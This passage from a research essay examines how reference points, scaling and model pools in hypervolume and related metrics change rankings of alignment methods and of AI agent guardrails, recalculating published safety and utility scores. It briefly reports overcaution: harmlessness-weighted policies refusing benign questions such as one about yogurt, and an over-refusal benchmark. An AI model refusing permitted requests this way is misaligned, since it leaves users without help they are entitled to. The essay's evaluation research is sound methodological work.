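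|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.921 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.410 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.325 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.560 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.186 |

Bone Soups and Rewarded Soups train a few specialist models and blend their parameters. Panacea builds the preference weights into a model's adapter layers, and Rewards-in-Context (RiC) writes target scores into the prompt.

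MAESTRO leads on hypervolume by about 1.1, several times the variation between seeds. It also has the highest average weighted score, which doesn't depend on a reference point. But the last column suggests that Bone Soups has a policy that scores higher on a single objective than any of MAESTRO's. A weighted average of two scores can't exceed the larger one, so on average over the seeds Bone Soups must have a policy that scores at least 2.41 on one of the objectives. With all the weight on one objective, the weighted score is the score on that objective, so neither of MAESTRO's single-objective settings can average more than 1.92 on its own objective. One of its mixed settings could score higher, but that would be odd for a model that follows its weights.

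MAESTRO therefore resembles family B, which has good compromises, and Bone Soups resembles family A, which has specialists. If Bone Soups leads by 0.49 on harmlessness, the gap formula implies that lowering the helpfulness reference by one unit cuts MAESTRO's hypervolume lead by 0.49, so the lead disappears after about 2.3 units. If Bone Soups' advantage is in helpfulness, lowering the harmlessness reference reduces MAESTRO's lead in the same way.

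A shift of 2.3 units is large. MAESTRO's hypervolume of 10.59 means that its front fits in a box whose sides average at least 3.25 units, so the shift is up to 70% of a typical side. The published order would probably stay the same with a margin of 20% or 40% instead of 10%, but perhaps not with one close to the full range, which some studies in evolutionary optimisation have used. Checking this exactly requires the average scores at each setting, which Lee and colleagues show in plots of the fronts.

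Their appendices repeat parts of the comparison with other learning rates, prompt templates, reward models and regularisation levels, among other changes, but none of these tests changes the reference point.

### A near-tie on summarisation

The lead is much less secure on the summarisation task, where one reward model scores the quality of a summary and another scores its faithfulness to the original post:

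| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 ± 0.111 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 1.871 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 ± 0.026 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.072 |
| RiC | 1.321 ± 0.035 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.080 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 ± 0.024 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.684 |
| Panacea | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 2.521 |

Lee and colleagues rank MAESTRO first on hypervolume here, as they do on the two BeaverTails tasks. But its lead over Bone Soups is 0.008, while MAESTRO's results vary by 0.111 from seed to seed, so the data don't show which method is better, even at the published reference point.

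A small change in the reference point could also reverse the ranking of MAESTRO and Bone Soups. If MAESTRO's best score on each objective comes from its single-objective setting, Bone Soups leads by at least 0.2 on one objective, and lowering the reference point by 0.04 on the other would give Bone Soups the larger hypervolume. That change is about 3% of the side of a square with an area of 1.478. The assumption about MAESTRO's best scores is weaker here than on BeaverTails, because many summarisation settings did worse than others on both objectives, so a mixed setting may well have the best score.

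Panacea has the lowest hypervolume but the highest average weighted score. It has both the best-served and the worst-served setting of any method in the table, which suggests it does very well on one objective and poorly on the other. If its strongest policies are barely above the reference on their weaker objective, their rectangles are long but thin, but in the average weighted score a high score on one objective can make up for a low one on the other. Under the same assumption about MAESTRO, lowering the reference on Panacea's weaker objective by about 1.1 units would move Panacea from last place to ahead of MAESTRO.

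Panacea's rank by hypervolume is therefore nearly the opposite of its rank by average weighted score. Developers may prefer Panacea if their users mostly want one of the two objectives, but probably not if they need a balanced summariser.

### Why a 10% margin may not be a 10% margin

For μ = 11 policies on a straight front, Brockhoff's threshold of 1 + 1/(μ − 1) is 1.1, and the 10% margin that Lee and colleagues subtract appears to match it exactly.

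However, the formula measures its margin from the nadir point of the front, whereas Lee and colleagues measure theirs from the lowest score of any method, including policies that others dominate. Suppose the best available front runs from 0 to 1 on both objectives, and a weak method has a policy that scores −0.5 on each. The range is then 1.5 and the margin is 0.15, so the reference point is at −0.65 on each objective, which is 65% of the front's range below its nadir point. A weak third method can reverse the order of the other two in this way, as in the earlier example.

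The reference point also depends on which methods count as "all methods". The results tables omit two methods that appear elsewhere in the study: MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each setting, and MO-ODPO, whose front collapsed when Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce it. Including either method's scores could lower the minimum, and with it the reference point for every other method.

Even if no method is weak, the match holds only if all eleven policies lie on the front. If only five of a method's summarisation policies were on the front, the formula would give a margin of 25%.

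The harmlessness score of the most harmless policy determines how much area a lower helpfulness reference adds, and the same study found that this score can depend on which reward model assigns it. On HH-RLHF, a dataset that includes harmless prompts, policies trained with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high harmlessness scores, but a second reward model, which no method had trained against, penalised them, so the same response could score positive on one model and negative on the other. When the training reward model is used for scoring, a lower helpfulness reference gives such refusals more credit. Lee and colleagues report hypervolumes for BeaverTails and summarisation but not for HH-RLHF, and they regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because refusing its prompts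 is the right response.

### Min–max scaling is the observed minimum under another name

Yang and colleagues first convert each score s to

s′ = (s − min)/(max − min),

and then compute hypervolume from zero on every objective. Zero looks like a neutral choice because it doesn't mention any method's scores. But a rescaled score of zero is the minimum, so each side of a policy's box has length (s − min)/(max − min). The numerator is the policy's margin over the lowest score, and the denominator is the same for every policy. Therefore

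hypervolume after scaling = hypervolume from the lowest scores ÷ product of the ranges.

Min–max scaling the scores and then using the origin as the reference point gives the same ranking as setting the reference point at the lowest unscaled scores with no margin, because the scaling divides every hypervolume by the same number. If those lowest scores come from the methods being compared, adding a weak method can still reverse the order of two others.

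The definition in Yang and colleagues' paper does not specify which scores supply the minimum and maximum. They could be averages for each policy or scores for single responses, and they could come from one group of users or from all users. The worst single score is usually much worse than the worst average, so using it would put the reference point further away.

This may make hypervolumes hard to compare even within the paper. In a pilot with 15 users on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, starting from a shared model raised hypervolume from 0.728 to 0.820. In the main results on the same dataset and base model, the best method averages 0.48. The two experiments group users differently, which may explain part of the gap, but they could also have used different minimums and maximums.

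Yang and colleagues' method, APO, has the highest or joint-highest hypervolume in 22 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and user group. It also has the highest average weighted score in 23 of them, so its lead doesn't depend on hypervolume alone. But the size of the lead varies with the metric. In one UltraFeedback group, APO's weighted score is 0.78 and RiC's is 0.35, a ratio of 2.2, but their hypervolumes are 0.48 and 0.03, a ratio of 16. With three objectives and a reference at zero, a policy that scores the same on every objective has a hypervolume equal to the cube of that score. The cubes of 0.78 and 0.35 are 0.47 and 0.04, close to the reported values.

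### One worst response as the reference

Zhu and colleagues apply hypervolume to individual responses, plotting each answer to a test question as a point with user welfare on one axis and LLM welfare on the other. Their reference point combines the lowest value of each welfare score across all methods and test questions, so a single garbled answer can set one of its coordinates.

They call this reference point global, which should give each method one hypervolume per dataset. But the values they report for their own method sometimes change with the opponent. The three opponents are versions of the model trained on user welfare alone, on LLM welfare alone, or on an equally weighted sum of the two:

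| Dataset | Against user welfare only | Against LLM welfare only | Against the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math (mathematics problems) | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| Medium (writing) | 0.093 | 0.428 | 0.119 |
| Ambig-QA (ambiguous questions) | 0.381 | 0.598 | 0.231 |
| WildGuard (safety) | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

On Medium, the largest value is 4.6 times the smallest. Recomputing the reference point for each pair of methods would produce such differences, as would counting only the responses that the opponent's responses don't dominate. In either case, a value of 0.428 in one column and 0.119 in another does not mean that the method performed better in the first comparison.

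GTAlign has the larger hypervolume in 10 of the 12 pairwise comparisons. One of the two exceptions shows a problem with computing hypervolume from single responses. On WildGuard, the weighted-sum model narrowly wins on hypervolume, by 0.574 to 0.571. But when Zhu and colleagues compare answers to the same question, GTAlign's answer is better on at least one welfare score and no worse on the other for 220 questions, and the weighted-sum model's for only 7. The hypervolume of a set of responses depends only on its outer edge, so a few excellent answers can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a model's best answers are weak evidence of how often it gives a harmful one.

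Zhu and colleagues tested how sensitive their results are to the weights inside each welfare score by changing the weights by 0.1 at a time. They measured the effect on the share of responses that reach the joint front, not on hypervolume, and used only one definition of the reference point.

### The base model's own score

*APEX* uses the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as its reference point, so the reference point doesn't depend on the competing methods. The paper's method, also called APEX, adjusts the weights of four objectives during training. The main comparison scores one final model per method, so each hypervolume is the product of that model's four improvements over the base model, with each score first divided by a rough maximum. APEX has 10.9 times the hypervolume of training with fixed equal weights.

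The paper describes three settings for the reference point, but two of them use the same point, which reflects performance early in training. Measured from that point, APEX's hypervolume is 3.2 times that of fixed weights. The two ratios are not directly comparable because the second comes from ten checkpoints per method on a separate test set.

To isolate the effect of the reference point, we can apply both points, and also zero, to the final scores in the main comparison. The table also includes two specialists, one trained only on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and one trained only to render text correctly:

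| Model | From the base model | From early training | From zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX | 0.0000449 | 0.00089 | 0.385 |
| PickScore only | 0.0000111 | 0.00066 | 0.312 |
| Fixed weights | 0.0000041 | 0.00038 | 0.358 |
| Text accuracy only | 0 | 0.00019 | 0.343 |

The first column matches the published values. APEX ranks first in every column, but its ratio to fixed weights falls from 10.9 to 2.3 and then to 1.08. The order of the other methods changes. The PickScore specialist ranks second when measured from the base model or from early training, but last when measured from zero, behind even the text specialist, which scores zero in the first column.

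The reversal occurs because the reference point changes the proportional size of the differences in PickScore. Among the four models, text accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.92 and PickScore from 22.4 to 23.5. The PickScore differences are proportionally tiny when measured from zero, so text accuracy matters far more, but they are large when measured from the base model's 21.7.

A base-model reference is appealing because it counts only improvements, but it makes results sensitive to small measurement errors. Fixed weights improve the aesthetic score by only 0.12, from 5.39 to 5.51, so an extra 0.06 would have raised their hypervolume by half. *APEX* reports single training runs, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

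The text specialist gets a hypervolume of zero because it scores below the base model by 0.01 on image quality and 0.07 on aesthetics, despite raising text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92. By the same standard, if a base chatbot answers almost every request, a safety-trained version that is any less helpful would also get zero, even if the training eliminated nearly all harmful answers. A base model is a fixed reference point, but using it implies that no gain in harmlessness can justify a loss of helpfulness.

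### When one objective is a cost

Mukherjee and Tanjim used a coding agent to search for harnesses that are accurate and safe and use few tokens. Their method, MoMHa, has the highest hypervolume of 15 variants, at 0.481, compared with 0.362 for MH, an earlier system that optimises only accuracy. The introduction reports both values without a reference point and leaves the details to an appendix.

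Accuracy and safety have a natural worst value of zero, but token use has no natural upper limit, so researchers have to choose one. DSPy, a competing prompt-tuning method, scores slightly higher than MoMHa on accuracy across seven kinds of task (0.542 to 0.539), but uses 2,229 tokens per example to MoMHa's 672. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, DSPy's hypervolume would be zero. MoMHa's margin below the limit is three times DSPy's when the limit is 3,000, but only 1.2 times when it is 10,000.

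The limit also determines how much accuracy a saved token is worth. During the search, Mukherjee and Tanjim add up the three objectives and treat 1,000 tokens as worth one percentage point of accuracy. If hypervolume measured accuracy from zero, then at MoMHa's scores a limit of 3,000 tokens would make 1,000 tokens worth about 23 percentage points, and a limit of 10,000 would make them worth about 6. Hypervolume would match the rate used in the search only if the limit were near 55,000 tokens per example.

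The finding that MH adds no volume beyond what the other variants cover may not depend on the reference point. If MH adds none because other harnesses dominate its own, the finding holds at every permissible reference point. If MH instead used more tokens than the limit allowed, a higher limit could give it some volume of its own.

### Hypervolume as a training signal

In these studies, the reference point affects how researchers score existing policies. When hypervolume guides training, the reference point also affects which policies the training produces.

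An early example for language models is HaM, which Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues introduced in December 2024 in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. HaM trains a diverse set of policies to maximize their combined hypervolume, so developers can choose among them without specifying weights in advance. Mukherjee and colleagues presented it as the first use in alignment of methods that cover the Pareto front before anyone states a preference.

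The theory of optimal μ-distributions predicts what such training would ideally produce. On a straight front where the losses of helpfulness and harmlessness both run from 0 to 1, the best two policies depend on the reference point as follows:

| Reference on both losses | First policy's loss of helpfulness | Second policy's loss of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
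| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 1 |

The developer gets two moderate assistants if the reference point is nearby, but the most helpful and the most harmless policies on the front if it is distant. If the reference point is strict on helpfulness (1.1) but lenient on harmlessness (2.0), the best two policies have helpfulness losses of 0 and 0.55, so the set includes the most harmful policy on the front but nothing close to the most harmless one.

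Dynamic reward weighting, a 2025 method by Lu and colleagues, uses hypervolume less directly, by scaling rewards with it. Suppose the best checkpoints so far are the three policies from earlier, (0.2, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2), with helpfulness first and higher scores better. A checkpoint at (0.6, 0.5) improves the compromise and adds 0.03 to the hypervolume for any reference point below all three policies. A checkpoint at (1.0, 0.1) is more helpful and less harmless than any of them, and adds 0.1 × (0.1 − r₂), where r₂ is the harmlessness reference. This is 0.01 if r₂ is 0, 0.03 if it is −0.2, and 0.052 if it is −0.42. A developer who sets r₂ below −0.2 therefore rewards the less harmless checkpoint more than the better compromise.

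Unlike rankings, these rewards also depend on the units of the scores. With r₂ at 0, the multiplier, 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(added hypervolume), is 0.545 for the first checkpoint and 0.515 for the second, both close to the minimum of 0.5. If both scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the added hypervolumes would be 100 times larger and the multipliers would be 1.99 and 1.64, so the same two checkpoints would affect training much more strongly.

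One objection to hypervolume as a training signal is that the gains almost vanish when candidates are close together. With three checkpoints at (0.49, 0.51), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), the middle one contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Its multiplier is then 0.50015, practically the same as for a checkpoint that adds nothing. Making the spacing ten times smaller makes this contribution a hundred times smaller. This is likely to be a problem early in training, when all the policies are still close to the model they started from.

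The policies at the ends of such a cluster lose less because their rectangles extend to the reference point. With the reference point at the origin, the checkpoint at (0.51, 0.49) contributes 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049, or 49 times as much as the middle one. With the reference point at (0.4, 0.4), it contributes 9 times as much. When candidates are clustered, most of the training signal therefore comes from the ends, and its strength there depends on the reference point. This helps the policies spread out but does little to improve the compromises between them.

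A training reward can also contain a reference point even when it isn't described in terms of hypervolume. Zhu and colleagues train their model on √(UL), where U is user welfare and L is LLM welfare, which is the square root of a single response's hypervolume measured from zero. They chose it partly because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. Training on it produced higher average values of √(UL) than the three other training rewards on all four datasets, but that comparison favours the model trained on the same formula. A small study with three human raters provides some outside support, since their satisfaction correlated with √(UL) at 0.77, although Zhu and colleagues do not report the corresponding correlation for a plain sum of the two scores.

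A formatting bonus also shifts the effective reference point in this formula away from zero. LLM welfare includes 0.2 points for putting the answer in the required format, which the trained model does almost every time. Those points no longer distinguish one response from another, so the rest of LLM welfare is in effect measured from −0.2. On WildGuard, the trained model averages 0.622 on user welfare and 0.824 on LLM welfare, so one point of user welfare is worth 0.824/0.622, or about 1.3 points of LLM welfare. Without the fixed 0.2 points, it would be worth 1.0, so the bonus makes user welfare count about 30% more in training.

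## Recalculating published safety and utility scores

A guardrail for an AI agent checks each action the agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sharing a link, before the agent carries it out. A stricter guardrail stops more harmful actions but also interrupts more legitimate work, a trade-off much like the one between harmlessness and helpfulness. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety rate and a utility rate for seven guardrails and for an agent without one. Recalculating hypervolume from these rates tests whether plausible reference points change the ranking of real systems.

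The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, worked through 100 cases from a security benchmark. The safety rate covers the 48 unsafe cases and the utility rate covers the 52 benign ones. Forty of the cases were prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Lin and colleagues plot the two rates against each other but do not compute hypervolume, so the hypervolumes below are new calculations from their published rates. Each system counts as a single policy, and its hypervolume is the product of its two margins over the reference point. Reference points give safety first and utility second, in per cent.

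| System | Safety | Utility | From (0, 0) | From (0, 67.31) | From (18.75, 67.31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 72.92 | 90.38 | 6,591 | 1,682 | 1,250 |
| TS-Guard | 66.67 | 90.38 | 6,026 | 1,538 | 1,106 |
| TRACES | 56.25 | 90.38 | 5,084 | 1,298 | 865 |
| PolicyGuard | 50.00 | 80.77 | 4,039 | 673 | 421 |
| GuardAgent | 50.00 | 76.92 | 3,846 | 481 | 300 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 31.25 | 90.38 | 2,824 | 721 | 288 |
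| SafePred | 41.67 | 67.31 | 2,805 | 0 | 0 |
| No guardrail | 18.75 | 94.23 | 1,767 | 505 | 0 |

### PolicyGuard and AgentDoG-1.5 change places twice

All three reference points are easy to defend. Zero is a natural minimum for a percentage, 67.31 is the lowest utility that any system achieved, and 18.75 is the safety rate of the undefended agent. With the reference point at (0, 0), PolicyGuard has a hypervolume of 4,039 and AgentDoG-1.5 has 2,824. Raising the utility reference to 67.31 reverses the ranking, with AgentDoG-1.5 at 721 and PolicyGuard at 673. If the safety reference is also raised to 18.75, PolicyGuard is higher again, at 421 to 288.

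With the safety floor at zero, the two tie at the utility floor u where

50 × (80.77 − u) = 31.25 × (90.38 − u).

This gives 18.75u = 1,214, so u is about 64.75. The lowest observed utility is less than three points above that. With the safety floor at 18.75, PolicyGuard and AgentDoG-1.5 tie at a utility floor of about 74.4, so PolicyGuard leads again at 67.31. For a developer who would not ship an agent with less than 80% utility, AgentDoG-1.5 is ahead again, by 130 to 24.

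Changing the reference point can reorder the guardrails only by moving AgentDoG-1.5. The other six keep the order in the table as long as they score above zero, because each is at least as good as the next on both rates. AgentDoG-1.5 is less safe than PolicyGuard, GuardAgent and SafePred but has higher utility than all three, so it can rank anywhere from fourth to seventh. With the reference point at (18.75, 0), it ranks seventh, scoring 1,130 to SafePred's 1,543.

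PolicyGuard scores higher under the rule Lee and colleagues use, which sets each coordinate of the reference point to the lowest observed score minus 10% of the range. The size of its lead depends on whether the undefended agent counts as one of the systems. If it does, the reference point is (13.33, 64.62) and PolicyGuard leads by 592 to 462. If it doesn't, AgentDoG-1.5 has the lowest safety rate, the reference point's safety coordinate rises to 27.08, and PolicyGuard leads by 361 to 106.

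Another natural reference point is the undefended agent, at (18.75, 94.23), much as *APEX* measures improvement from its base model. Every guardrail then scores zero, because each one reduces utility. DreamGuard raises the number of unsafe cases handled safely from 9 to 35 and loses two benign tasks, yet it scores the same as SafePred, which loses fourteen.

### DreamGuard's first place depends on a tie

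No other guardrail has a higher safety rate or a higher utility rate than DreamGuard, so DreamGuard ranks first at every reference point that gives any guardrail a score above zero.

This doesn't extend to the undefended agent, which has higher utility. With a safety floor of zero, it ties with DreamGuard at a utility floor of about 89%. At a utility floor of 90%, the undefended agent scores 79 and DreamGuard 28. An evaluator who accepts almost no loss of utility therefore ranks the undefended agent above DreamGuard, the best guardrail.

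DreamGuard's lead over the other guardrails is also fragile. DreamGuard, TS-Guard, TRACES and AgentDoG-1.5 each completed 47 of 52 benign tasks, a utility rate of 90.38%. If TS-Guard had completed one more, neither of the top two would dominate the other, and TS-Guard would lead whenever the safety floor was zero and the utility floor was above about 70%. With the reference point at (0, 75), for example, TS-Guard's hypervolume would be 1,154 and DreamGuard's would be 1,122.

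On safety, DreamGuard leads TS-Guard by three cases out of 48. Lin and colleagues report that a paired test on individual cases favours DreamGuard with p < 0.05. But for a single run with these totals, an exact two-sided test would give a p-value of at least 0.25, even if the guardrails differed on only those three cases. Lin and colleagues ran the experiment three times and may have pooled the runs, but they kept the data splits fixed. The repeated runs therefore show how much the agent's behaviour varies on the same cases, not how the guardrails would do on new ones.

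Each guardrail also appears at only one setting. DreamGuard has adjustable alarm thresholds, which Lin and colleagues calibrate to a target false-alarm rate. A looser threshold would probably trade some safety for utility. Testing each adjustable guardrail at several thresholds would produce a set of policies with its own Pareto front.

### Which reversals exceed sampling error

One case changes a safety rate by 2.1 points and a utility rate by 1.9. The standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary across new samples of cases, is about 7 points for PolicyGuard's safety rate and 5 points for its utility rate. The next table compares the hypervolumes of PolicyGuard and AgentDoG-1.5, allowing for errors of this size. The comparison assumes that the two guardrails' errors are independent and that the reference point is fixed.

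| Reference point | Ahead | Lead, in standard errors | Fewest changed cases that would reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | PolicyGuard | 1.4 | 7 |
| (0, 67.31) | AgentDoG-1.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (18.75, 67.31) | PolicyGuard | 0.5 | 3 |

None of these leads reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. AgentDoG-1.5's lead would disappear if PolicyGuard completed one more benign task. The reference point in that row is also uncertain, because it comes from SafePred's utility rate. If SafePred had completed two fewer tasks, the reference point would have dropped to 63.46, below the crossover at 64.75, and PolicyGuard would have led. Setting the reference point at the lowest observed score makes the comparison of two systems depend on sampling error in a third.

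Both guardrails faced the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison could be more precise, but Lin and colleagues publish only totals. A reversal requires AgentDoG-1.5 to have truly higher utility. Otherwise PolicyGuard, if it really is safer, dominates it and scores higher from every permissible reference point. AgentDoG-1.5's advantage is five benign tasks. Even in the most favourable case, where those were the only tasks on which the two differed, an exact two-sided test would give p = 0.06. The data therefore don't firmly establish a trade-off between these two guardrails, which leaves the reversal in doubt.

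AgentDoG-1.5's other possible reversals are no better supported. It differs from GuardAgent by just under two standard errors on each rate. It clearly has higher utility than SafePred, but their safety rates differ by only about one standard error.

The three weaker guardrails, PolicyGuard, GuardAgent and SafePred, each improve safety by 23 to 31 points over the undefended agent and lose 13 to 27 points of utility. All six differences exceed two standard errors. With the reference point at (0, 0), all three guardrails score higher than the undefended agent. With it at (0, 75), the undefended agent scores 361, PolicyGuard 288, GuardAgent 96 and SafePred zero. The exact reference points at which the rankings change are uncertain, but the choice of reference point appears to determine whether these guardrails score better than no guardrail.

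### Two families built from the same specialists

A similar test for families of policies needs the scores at each preference weight, which many studies show only in plots. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) print these scores for two methods in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. Both methods start from the same three versions of Llama 2 7B, one each trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Rewarded soups blends the three models' parameters. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues introduce, keeps the models separate and combines their predictions to choose each token (a word or part of one).

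Shi and colleagues scored responses to 2,000 prompts at ten mixed weightings. At every weighting, rewarded soups scored higher on helpfulness and MOD scored higher on harmlessness. With equal weights on all three objectives, rewarded soups scored 0.49 on helpfulness and 0.22 on harmlessness, while MOD scored 0.15 and 0.50. It seems the reference point could easily decide this comparison.

However, with all the weight on one objective, both methods simply return the specialist for that objective. The two families therefore have the same best scores, 1.91 on helpfulness and 1.62 on harmlessness. By the gap formula, moving the reference point cannot change the difference between their hypervolumes as long as it stays below all the policies. The table sets humour aside and gives helpfulness first:

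| Reference point | Rewarded soups | MOD |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.83, −1.15), the lowest scores | 3.233 | 3.111 |
| (−1.10, −1.43), with a 10% margin | 4.827 | 4.704 |
| (−3, −3) | 18.328 | 18.205 |

The last reference point comes from *One Model for All* (2026), which uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness reward models but rescales their scores. Rewarded soups leads by 0.123 in every row. It also leads 0.167 to 0.139 when the reference point is (0, 0), although that point excludes most of the policies.

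If an evaluator leaves out the specialists and compares only the ten mixed weightings, the best scores differ. Rewarded soups reaches 1.73 on helpfulness to MOD's 1.60, and MOD reaches 1.42 on harmlessness to rewarded soups' 1.31. For a reference point (r₁, r₂) below all the remaining policies, the lead of rewarded soups is now

0.0645 + 0.11r₁ − 0.13r₂.

The lead is 0.113 with the reference point at the lowest observed scores and 0.117 with a 10% margin. Lowering both coordinates by the same amount increases the lead. To put MOD ahead while keeping the harmlessness reference at its lowest observed score, the evaluator would have to lower the helpfulness reference from −0.65 to below −1.67. A 43% margin on helpfulness with none on harmlessness would be hard to justify.

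Even with the specialists included, MOD has the larger hypervolume, by at most 0.05, if the harmlessness reference is above about 0.13 and the helpfulness reference is at or below the lowest score. A harmlessness minimum this high excludes the four most helpful policies in each family. This could suit a developer who would never ship those policies, but they would need a reason for that particular minimum.

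When the specialists are included, no reference point below all the policies reverses the order, and when they are excluded, only a lopsided one does. Measurement error threatens the result more. Rewarded soups would lose its lead if all ten of its mixed policies scored 0.05 lower on helpfulness, which is less than 2% of the range of helpfulness scores. Shi and colleagues do not report a spread for these scores. Lee and colleagues, using the same two reward models on different prompts, found that the hypervolume of rewarded soups varied by 0.08 between training runs. Some of that variation would cancel in this comparison because both methods use the same specialists.

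### What happens when humour counts

MOD scores higher on humour than rewarded soups at all ten weightings, so leaving out humour removes one of its advantages. When the hypervolume covers all three objectives and includes the specialists, with the reference point set at a 10% margin below the lowest scores, MOD leads by 7.91 to 7.78. In Shi and colleagues' own comparison, MOD also has the higher weighted score at seven of the ten weightings.

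The reference point matters again when humour is included as a third objective. Rewarded soups has a hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness that is 0.123 larger than MOD's, so lowering the humour reference by one unit improves its three-objective hypervolume relative to MOD's by 0.123. Rewarded soups overtakes MOD when the humour reference falls below −1.68, which is below the lowest humour score by about 60% of the humour range. MOD therefore stays ahead with the usual 10% margin, but rewarded soups would have the larger hypervolume with a margin of 100% on humour and 10% on the other two objectives.

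## Hidden baselines in other comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness

Many evaluations compare models on helpfulness and harmlessness without computing hypervolume. They average the two scores, divide one by the other, plot both, or rate models by how often people prefer them. Some of these methods have an implicit reference point, though none requires researchers to state one. The results of others depend on the units of the scores or on which other models are in the comparison.

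### A test of zero, scale and pool

Three kinds of change reveal nothing new about two models, so ideally none of them would reverse their order. An evaluator can shift an objective's zero by adding the same constant to every model's score. They can change its scale by multiplying every score by the same positive number. They can also change the pool by adding or removing a third model. The table shows which changes can reverse the order under each method:

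| Method | New zero | New scale | New pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | no | no | no |
| Average of the two scores | no | yes | no |
| Product of the two scores | yes | no | no |
| Ratio of helpfulness to harm | yes | no | no |
| Harmonic mean | yes | yes | no |
| Average after min–max scaling | no | no | yes |
| Average rank | no | no | yes |
| Quadrants split at the medians | no | no | yes |

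The earlier policies P and Q, at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7) with helpfulness first, both average 0.7. They stay tied if a constant is added to every harmlessness score, because both averages rise equally. But if the evaluator marks harmlessness out of 2 instead of 1, Q leads by 1.05 to 0.95, while marking only helpfulness out of 2 puts P ahead by 1.15 to 1.05.

Rescaling either score doesn't change how policies rank by the product of helpfulness and harmlessness, but moving a score's zero point can. The product equals a single policy's hypervolume with the reference point at zero, so Q leads here and, as before, shifting the zero can put P ahead.

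Ratios of helpfulness to harm also depend on a baseline. If harm is 1 minus harmlessness, the ratio is 2.33 for Q and 1.8 for P. A stricter judge who added 0.5 to the harm of both models would put P ahead, by 0.90 to 0.875.

Adding a constant to one of the scores or rescaling it can change which of P and Q has the higher harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. Q leads by 0.70 to 0.64 on the original scores. P leads by 0.95 to 0.88 if the evaluator adds 0.5 to the harmlessness scores, and by 0.153 to 0.127 if the evaluator instead divides the helpfulness scores by ten.

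These answers follow from the formulas, without any comparison to hypervolume. Averages, ranks and quadrants are only analogous to hypervolume. The results on distant reference points and extreme policies don't show how often these other methods mislead people in practice.

### How a third model breaks a tie

When P and Q are the only models, min–max scaling gives each of them 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, so their averages tie. A third model can put either one ahead:

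| Pool | Average for P | Average for Q |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P, Q and a model at (0.9, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| P, Q and a model at (0.3, 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Neither added model is a serious competitor, since P dominates the one at (0.9, 0.1) and Q dominates the one at (0.3, 0.7). The unsafe model widens the range of harmlessness from 0.2 to 0.6, so Q's lead of 0.2 on that objective now counts for a third of a point instead of a full point. P's lead in helpfulness still counts in full. Adding a very unsafe model to a leaderboard therefore makes safety matter less in ranking the others.

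When researchers apply min–max scaling before computing hypervolume, the pool of models being compared affects the ranking through the lowest score on each objective. If they average the scaled scores instead, the lowest scores cancel out of the comparison, and the pool affects the ranking through the range of scores on each objective.

Replacing scores with ranks removes the units, but the result still depends on which models are in the pool. When the pool contains only P and Q, each ranks first on one objective and second on the other, so both have an average rank of 1.5. A third model at (0.8, 0.1) ranks between them on helpfulness and pushes Q down to third. P's average rank is still 1.5, but Q's is now 2.

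Median lines can reverse a comparison in the same way, because the medians depend on which other models are included. If two more models are added at (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3), the medians are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. P is then above both medians, while Q counts as safe but unhelpful. If the two added models are instead at (0.1, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6), the medians are 0.5 and 0.6, so Q is above both and P counts as helpful but unsafe.

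### Scatter plots and median lines

A plain scatter plot avoids these problems as long as readers use it only to check dominance. Whether one model is above and to the right of another doesn't depend on where zero is set, how the axes are scaled or which other models are plotted.

Readers probably also judge how close each model looks to the ideal corner, which depends on the range of each axis. On a square plot with both axes running from 0 to 1, Q is closer to the top right corner than P. Q's distance is 0.42 times the length of the plot's side, and P's is 0.51. If the helpfulness axis starts at 0.6 instead, P is closer, with a distance of 0.56 compared with 0.81 for Q. Cropping an axis stretches the differences along it, much as a change of units does in an average.

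*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) adds median lines to such a plot. Its benchmark has 1,235 tasks in English and Korean on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. Each task pairs a prompt designed to elicit harmful content with a benign prompt on a similar topic. The harm score is the severity-weighted share of specific harmful elements that a response contains, and over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that a model declines. The plot shows both measures for 14 models and shades the quadrant where both are below the median as ideal.

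Because each line is a median, about half the models will be on the wrong side of it, however safe the whole group is. The lines also depend on which models are included. Several of the open-weight models have high harm scores and low over-refusal. Leaving them out would probably lower the median for harm and raise the median for over-refusal, so a model near a line could change quadrant without any change in its behaviour.

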